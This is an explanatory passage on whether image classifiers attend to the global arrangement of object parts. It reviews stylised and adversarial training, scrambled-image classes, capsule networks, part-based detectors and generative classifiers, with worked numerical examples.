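Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, tested this with an odd-one-out task. Each trial used a photograph and two disrupted versions of it, made with the texture program of Gatys and colleagues, which keeps local features but loses their global layout. A network's choice was the image whose last-layer representation differed most from those of the other two. The correct answer was always the original photograph, and guessing would be right a third of the time.

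An ordinary ResNet-50 chose correctly in 69.4% of trials, and the ResNet-50 trained only on stylised pictures in 52.6%. People, who saw the images for 0.8 seconds, chose correctly in 85.5%. The stylised network may have done worse because it had never seen ordinary photographs. When Wen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs with some stylised pictures added, it reached 73.3%. Stylised training therefore need not reduce sensitivity to layout, but adding stylised pictures increased it only slightly.

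Maps of the pixels that most affected the stylised network suggest why. For a picture of an owl, the network depended mainly on one eye. An eye is still recognisable after a change of style, so a network can rely on eyes instead of brushwork. The odd-one-out task keeps the eyes and changes their surroundings, so relying on eyes doesn't help.

This agrees with the anagram test, in which stylised training barely affected the Configural Shape Score. Doshi and colleagues also found that removing the background texture from the cue-conflict images raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as stylised training did on the original images. Shape bias can therefore rise substantially without any change to the network.

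### Training on perturbed images

Adversarial training aims at the first goal, resistance to small perturbations. At each step, a program searches for the permitted perturbation *δ* that most increases the loss *L* on a training image *x* with label *y*. It then adjusts the network's weights *θ* to reduce the loss on the perturbed image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

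Here *ε* is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. In a linear classifier, as calculated earlier, a perturbation can reduce the correct class's lead by up to *ε* times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The table compares two invented features for *ε* = 1/255 to show how this affects the choice of features.

| Feature | Average lead without a perturbation | Sum of weight sizes | Largest reduction | Lead left |
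|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern across the whole picture | 6 | 1,505 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| Dark wheel against a pale road | 4 | 255 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Ordinary training favours the faint pattern because it gives the larger lead, while adversarial training favours the wheel because more of its lead survives the perturbation. This also helps explain why the gradients of adversarially trained networks are often easier to recognise. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the lead with respect to the image is the list of weights. Changing an image along that gradient would add an almost invisible pattern if the classifier relied on the faint pattern, and a visible wheel if it relied on the wheel.

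The wheel is still a local feature, and the formula doesn't include the frame's position. We therefore expect adversarial training to make the network more resistant to perturbations but not much more sensitive to arrangement, which is consistent with the evidence. Adversarial training made features of the data harder to manipulate in the experiments by Crawford and colleagues, and it increased shape bias with little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score. Doshi and colleagues also found a higher shape bias without a higher score in networks that pass on only the most active units in each layer.

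*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* also found that an adversarially trained AlexNet had more colour and texture detectors than an ordinary AlexNet, although its texture detectors no longer strongly favoured texture over shape. The network evidently gained a stronger shape bias without replacing its local detectors with detectors for whole objects.

In these results, adversarial training makes a network much more resistant to perturbations without changing its performance on anagrams, which test sensitivity to arrangement. That would be surprising if perturbations worked mainly because networks neglect arrangement.

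### Scrambled objects as a separate class

Wen and colleagues gave every ImageNet class a second, disrupted class, making 2,000 in all, so that the labels distinguished scrambled objects from intact ones. Stylised and adversarial training provide no such labels. A picture of a dog belonged in "dog", and a version of it made by a texture program belonged in "disrupted dog". Each new class had 100 images.

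| Training of ResNet-50 | Top-1 accuracy, photographs | Top-1 accuracy, stylised pictures | Odd-one-out task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 26.1% | 69.4% |
| Stylised pictures added | 78.1% | 52.2% | 73.3% |
| Disrupted classes added | 77.7% | 24.9% | 98.6% |
| Both added | 77.8% | 52.2% | 98.7% |

The small differences in accuracy on photographs mean little, because the ordinary network was pretrained with a different set-up. The other differences are much larger. Training with disrupted classes improved performance on the odd-one-out task but not on stylised pictures, while training on stylised pictures did roughly the opposite. Wen and colleagues concluded that ignoring texture and using global structure are separate abilities.

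The score of 98.6% probably overstates how well the network learned global structure, because the same kind of program made the disrupted images for training and testing. The network could have learned to recognise traces of that program. The network that Nguyen and colleagues retrained on fooling images appeared to do this. A fairer test would disrupt objects by a method not used in training.

In ordinary use, the network also still assigns a normal class label to a disrupted object. When Wen and colleagues tested it on the usual 1,000 classes, they added the logits of each class and its disrupted counterpart. For example, an intact dog might score 9 for "dog" and 1 for "disrupted dog", and a disrupted dog might score 1 and 9. Both total 10, so both get the label "dog". Keeping the two classes separate would allow the output to distinguish intact objects from disrupted ones.

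Changing the training task can also preserve information about layout without training on disrupted images. A ViT-B trained on class labels scored 54.8% on the odd-one-out task, while a network of the same design trained to fill in hidden patches scored 93.7%, above the human average. Wen and colleagues also trained a small network to predict a patch's location from the transformer's representation of it. This became harder in the deeper layers of both transformers, but much more so in the one trained on class labels. However, training to fill in patches tends to make a network record fine visual detail, so the high score may partly come from detecting small defects in the disrupted images.

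### Withholding the label

*Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* comes closest to testing the third goal. The researchers shuffled the patches of training images, rotated each patch separately, or replaced the central patches with patches from the border. They then added a second term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{photographs}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{altered}}$$

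where *λ* sets the importance of the altered images. In one version, the target for every altered image was an equal probability for each class. With 1,000 classes, the altered-image loss is 6.9 when the network gives each class 0.1%. If the network gives one class 99% and divides the rest equally, the loss is 11.5. Training therefore discourages a confident answer to a scrambled picture.

In another version, training rewarded the network for giving an altered image very different probabilities from the original. This does not necessarily make the network withhold a label, because a confident wrong label earns a larger reward. If the network is certain that the original is a dog, equal probabilities across all classes for the altered image give a distance of about 1, while complete confidence in "toaster" gives about 1.41.

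Networks trained with either version gave the altered images their original labels at a rate close to chance. For the version with equal probabilities, this is good evidence that a network can learn to withhold labels from some scrambled pictures. But the network may have learned to detect the grid that shuffling or rotation creates, rather than the misplaced parts. If so, it might still label a heap of wheels "bicycle" if the picture had no grid lines.

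The training also had only a small effect on other errors. The table shows top-1 accuracy for a ViT-B/16 trained with rotated patches and equal target probabilities.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With altered images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| ImageNet-A, difficult natural photographs | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| ImageNet-C, noise, blur and other damage | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet-R, cartoons and other artwork | 20.3% | 21.4% |

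On ImageNet-C, the gain amounted to about 3% fewer errors. This suggests that reliance on features that survive when patches are rotated caused few of the remaining mistakes, or that the training only partly removed that reliance. Most objects in these test sets are also intact, so a network could make many of the mistakes even if it always rejected scrambled objects.

The models trained on altered images with the original labels, mentioned earlier, show how little a model needs the correct layout to classify the standard test photographs. A ViT-B/16 trained only on shuffled images classified 79.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, about five points less than the normal version. Its accuracy on the artwork in ImageNet-R was 17 points lower. Layout, or features that depend on it, therefore seems to matter more when the surface appearance is unfamiliar.

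### Parts that must agree

Another approach builds the comparison of parts into the network. In most networks, a feature detector outputs a single number. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) grouped units into capsules, each of which outputs a vector, or list of numbers. The vector's length represents the probability that a part or object is present, and its direction represents the pose, which includes properties such as position, size and angle.

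The network uses each part's pose to predict the pose of every object the part might belong to. For example, it predicts an upright face from an upright eye, and a face on its side from a mouth on its side. The predictions for the face agree if the parts are normally arranged, and should disagree if the right parts are in the wrong places.

The network compares the predictions as follows:

1. It multiplies the vector *u*ᵢ of part *i* by a learned table of weights *W*ᵢⱼ to get the part's prediction for object *j*.
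2. It adds up the predictions for each object. At first, each part divides its contribution equally among the possible objects.
3. It rescales the sum *s*ⱼ so that its length lies between 0 and 1 but its direction stays the same.
4. It increases a part's contribution to the objects whose vectors point the same way as the part's prediction, and reduces its contribution to the others.
5. It repeats the last three steps, usually for a total of three rounds.

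The rescaled vector is

$$v_j = \frac{|s_j|^2}{1 + |s_j|^2} \cdot \frac{s_j}{|s_j|}$$

Suppose there are only two parts and two possible objects, a face and a house. The direction of each part's prediction represents the object's angle, and the parts' predictions for the house always cancel out.

| Position of the mouth | Predictions for the face | Length of "face", first round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
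| Upright | (2, 0) and (2, 0) | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Turned by 90 degrees | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Turned by 180 degrees | (2, 0) and (−2, 0) | 0 | 0 |

In a capsule network, agreement between the parts' predictions makes a face more probable, but the face capsule stays quite active even when the mouth is turned on its side. The capsule still sums the parts' predictions, so partial agreement or one very long prediction vector can be enough to activate it. Training can make the capsule more selective by adjusting the weights so that predictions from wrongly arranged parts cancel out.

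The loss also makes it possible to withhold a label. Sabour and colleagues trained the vector for each digit present to be at least 0.9 long and the vector for each absent digit to be at most 0.1. Unlike softmax probabilities, these lengths don't have to add up to 1, so an unfamiliar image could leave all ten vectors short.

### What capsules achieved

Sabour and colleagues reported that their capsule network had an error rate of 0.25% on handwritten digits, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network. They then trained both kinds of network on digits in different positions and tested them on digits that were also rotated, stretched or otherwise transformed. The capsule network classified 79% of these correctly and the convolutional network 66%, although the two were equally accurate on digits that varied only in position.

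This is evidence that capsules handle changes of viewpoint better, but it does not show that they reject misplaced parts, because rotating or stretching a whole digit leaves its strokes in much the same relation to one another. The agreement step also did not produce all of the improvement. Without an extra task described below, the error rate was 0.34% with one round of agreement and 0.35% with three.

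An ensemble of seven capsule networks had an error rate of 10.6% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. This was about the same as the first convolutional networks tested on it. Sabour and colleagues attributed the result partly to the photographs' varied backgrounds, because capsules tend to model everything in an image.

*Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) examined 121 capsule designs to see whether the networks really assigned parts to different wholes. In a five-layer network, capsules in the second layer effectively had only 1.7 capsules to connect to in the third, although about seven were active there. Capsules in the third layer had similarly few options. The connections hardly changed from one image to the next, so they could not represent which parts belonged to which objects in a particular image.

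Many capsules also became inactive during training, leaving only about six of the 16 in the fourth layer active. Mitterreiter and colleagues traced this to training signals that became too weak to reactivate them. They cite 60.07% as the best ImageNet accuracy for a capsule design, when the best convolutional networks and transformers had reached about 90%.

Capsule networks did not reliably resist perturbations either. According to Mitterreiter and colleagues, Michels and colleagues in 2019 and Gu, Wu and Tresp in 2021 found them as easy to fool as convolutional networks. But if the agreement step makes almost the same connections for every image, capsule networks don't really enforce arrangement, and these results don't settle whether a network that truly checked the layout would be safer.

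Newer work tries to repair capsule networks or test them more precisely. *MSPCaps* (2025) compares predictions from features of several sizes and keeps the pairs that agree most. It reports better accuracy and robustness than other capsule networks, which are much easier to beat on accuracy than the best ordinary classifiers. *SynDaCaTE* (2025) introduces artificial images with known parts, so researchers can separately test whether a network finds the parts and whether it combines them correctly. *Modern GLOM* (2026) drops the agreement step. Each part makes its own copy of the vector for the whole, and parts with similar copies belong to the same object.

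### A penalty for misplaced parts

Before deep networks became dominant, some object detectors searched for parts explicitly and penalised those in unusual places. In a simplified deformable part model, the score for an object is

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \max_{p}\,\big[m_i(p) - d_i(p)\big]$$

where *m*ᵢ(*p*) measures how well part *i* matches the image at position *p*, and *d*ᵢ(*p*) is a penalty that grows with the distance from the part's expected position. The program chooses the best position for each part.

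Suppose a bicycle has two wheels, each with a match score of 4, and a frame with a match score of 3. Nothing matches anywhere else, and the penalty is 0.1 times the squared distance in pixels.

| Picture | Score |
|---|---|
| Normal bicycle | 11 |
| One wheel moved by 5 pixels | 8.5 |
| One wheel moved by 10 pixels | 7 |
| All three parts moved far away | 0 |

Moving a wheel by 10 pixels would subtract 10 points, so the program treats the wheel as missing, which subtracts only 4. Extra wheels add nothing, because each of the two wheel parts can match only one position. Five loose wheels could therefore score at most 8, and only if two of them were in the right places. The classifier that averages local evidence, by contrast, scored them higher than the bicycle.

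The model rejects a scrambled bicycle only if the threshold is high enough. With a threshold of 6, it would accept a bicycle with one wheel in the wrong place.

*Detecting People in Cubist Art* (2014) tested this kind of detector on paintings by Picasso, which often break up and rearrange parts of the body. The detector found human figures better than the three other methods tested, including R-CNN, which uses a convolutional network, but far worse than people did. The study suggests that part-based methods succeed because some medium-sized parts remain intact in the paintings. Tolerating misplaced parts helps in this task but would be a fault in a system meant to withhold a label from scrambled objects.

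### Explaining the whole image

A generative classifier models the entire image, including parts that don't help to separate the classes. The capsule network had a small generative component, a second network that redrew the digit from the vector for the correct class. Adding this redrawing task to training reduced the error rate with three rounds of routing from 0.35% to 0.25%.

Sabour and colleagues also tested the network on pairs of overlapping digits, where its error rate was 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for a convolutional network. In one picture of an 8 and a 1, the loop of the 8 did not activate "0", apparently because the 8 already accounted for it. A classifier that merely collected evidence for loops would have more difficulty with such a picture.

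A full generative classifier estimates *p*(*x*|*y*), the probability of the image given each class. If all classes are equally common, it computes the probability of class *k* as

$$p(k|x) = \frac{p(x|k)}{\sum_j p(x|j)}$$

This formula doesn't automatically make the classifier reject misplaced parts. Suppose that for an image of an intact bicycle, the natural logarithm of *p*(*x*|*y*) is −1,000 for "bicycle" and −1,010 for "unicycle". Scrambling the parts lowers these values to −1,400 and −1,410. The image is now much less likely under both classes, but the difference is still 10, so the confidence in "bicycle" stays at 99.995%. To withhold the label, the system must also check whether *p*(*x*|*y*) is too low even for the best-scoring class. That check can be unreliable, because the value also depends on other properties of the image, such as how much fine detail it contains.

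In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019), Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues trained generative classifiers that resisted perturbations of handwritten digits, but this resistance did not carry over to the photographs in CIFAR-10. They also proved that even a nearly optimal generative classifier is not guaranteed to detect perturbed images.

Diffusion models later made this approach practical for larger photographs. The program adds noise to a picture and has the model estimate that noise, given a description such as "a photo of a bicycle". It repeats this for every class and chooses the description that gives the smallest error. With 1,000 classes and 100 noise samples for each, one image would need 100,000 runs of the model, whereas an ordinary classifier needs one. Programs can reduce the number of runs by discarding unlikely classes early.

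Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used text-to-image models as classifiers. One of them, Imagen, had a shape bias of 99% in the cue-conflict test, slightly above the human figure. The models' accuracy on distorted images was also close to people's. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), Li, Kumar and Pathak found that generative classifiers relied less than discriminative ones on misleading associations in the training data. They attribute this to the fact that generative classifiers must model all the features of an image, not only those that most easily separate the classes.

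These results support the argument that discriminative training encourages shortcuts. They are weaker evidence about arrangement, because shape bias can come from local contours, as it did in the stylised networks. A direct test would run diffusion-based classifiers on the anagrams, then measure how much worse their best explanation of an ordinary photograph becomes when its parts are rearranged.
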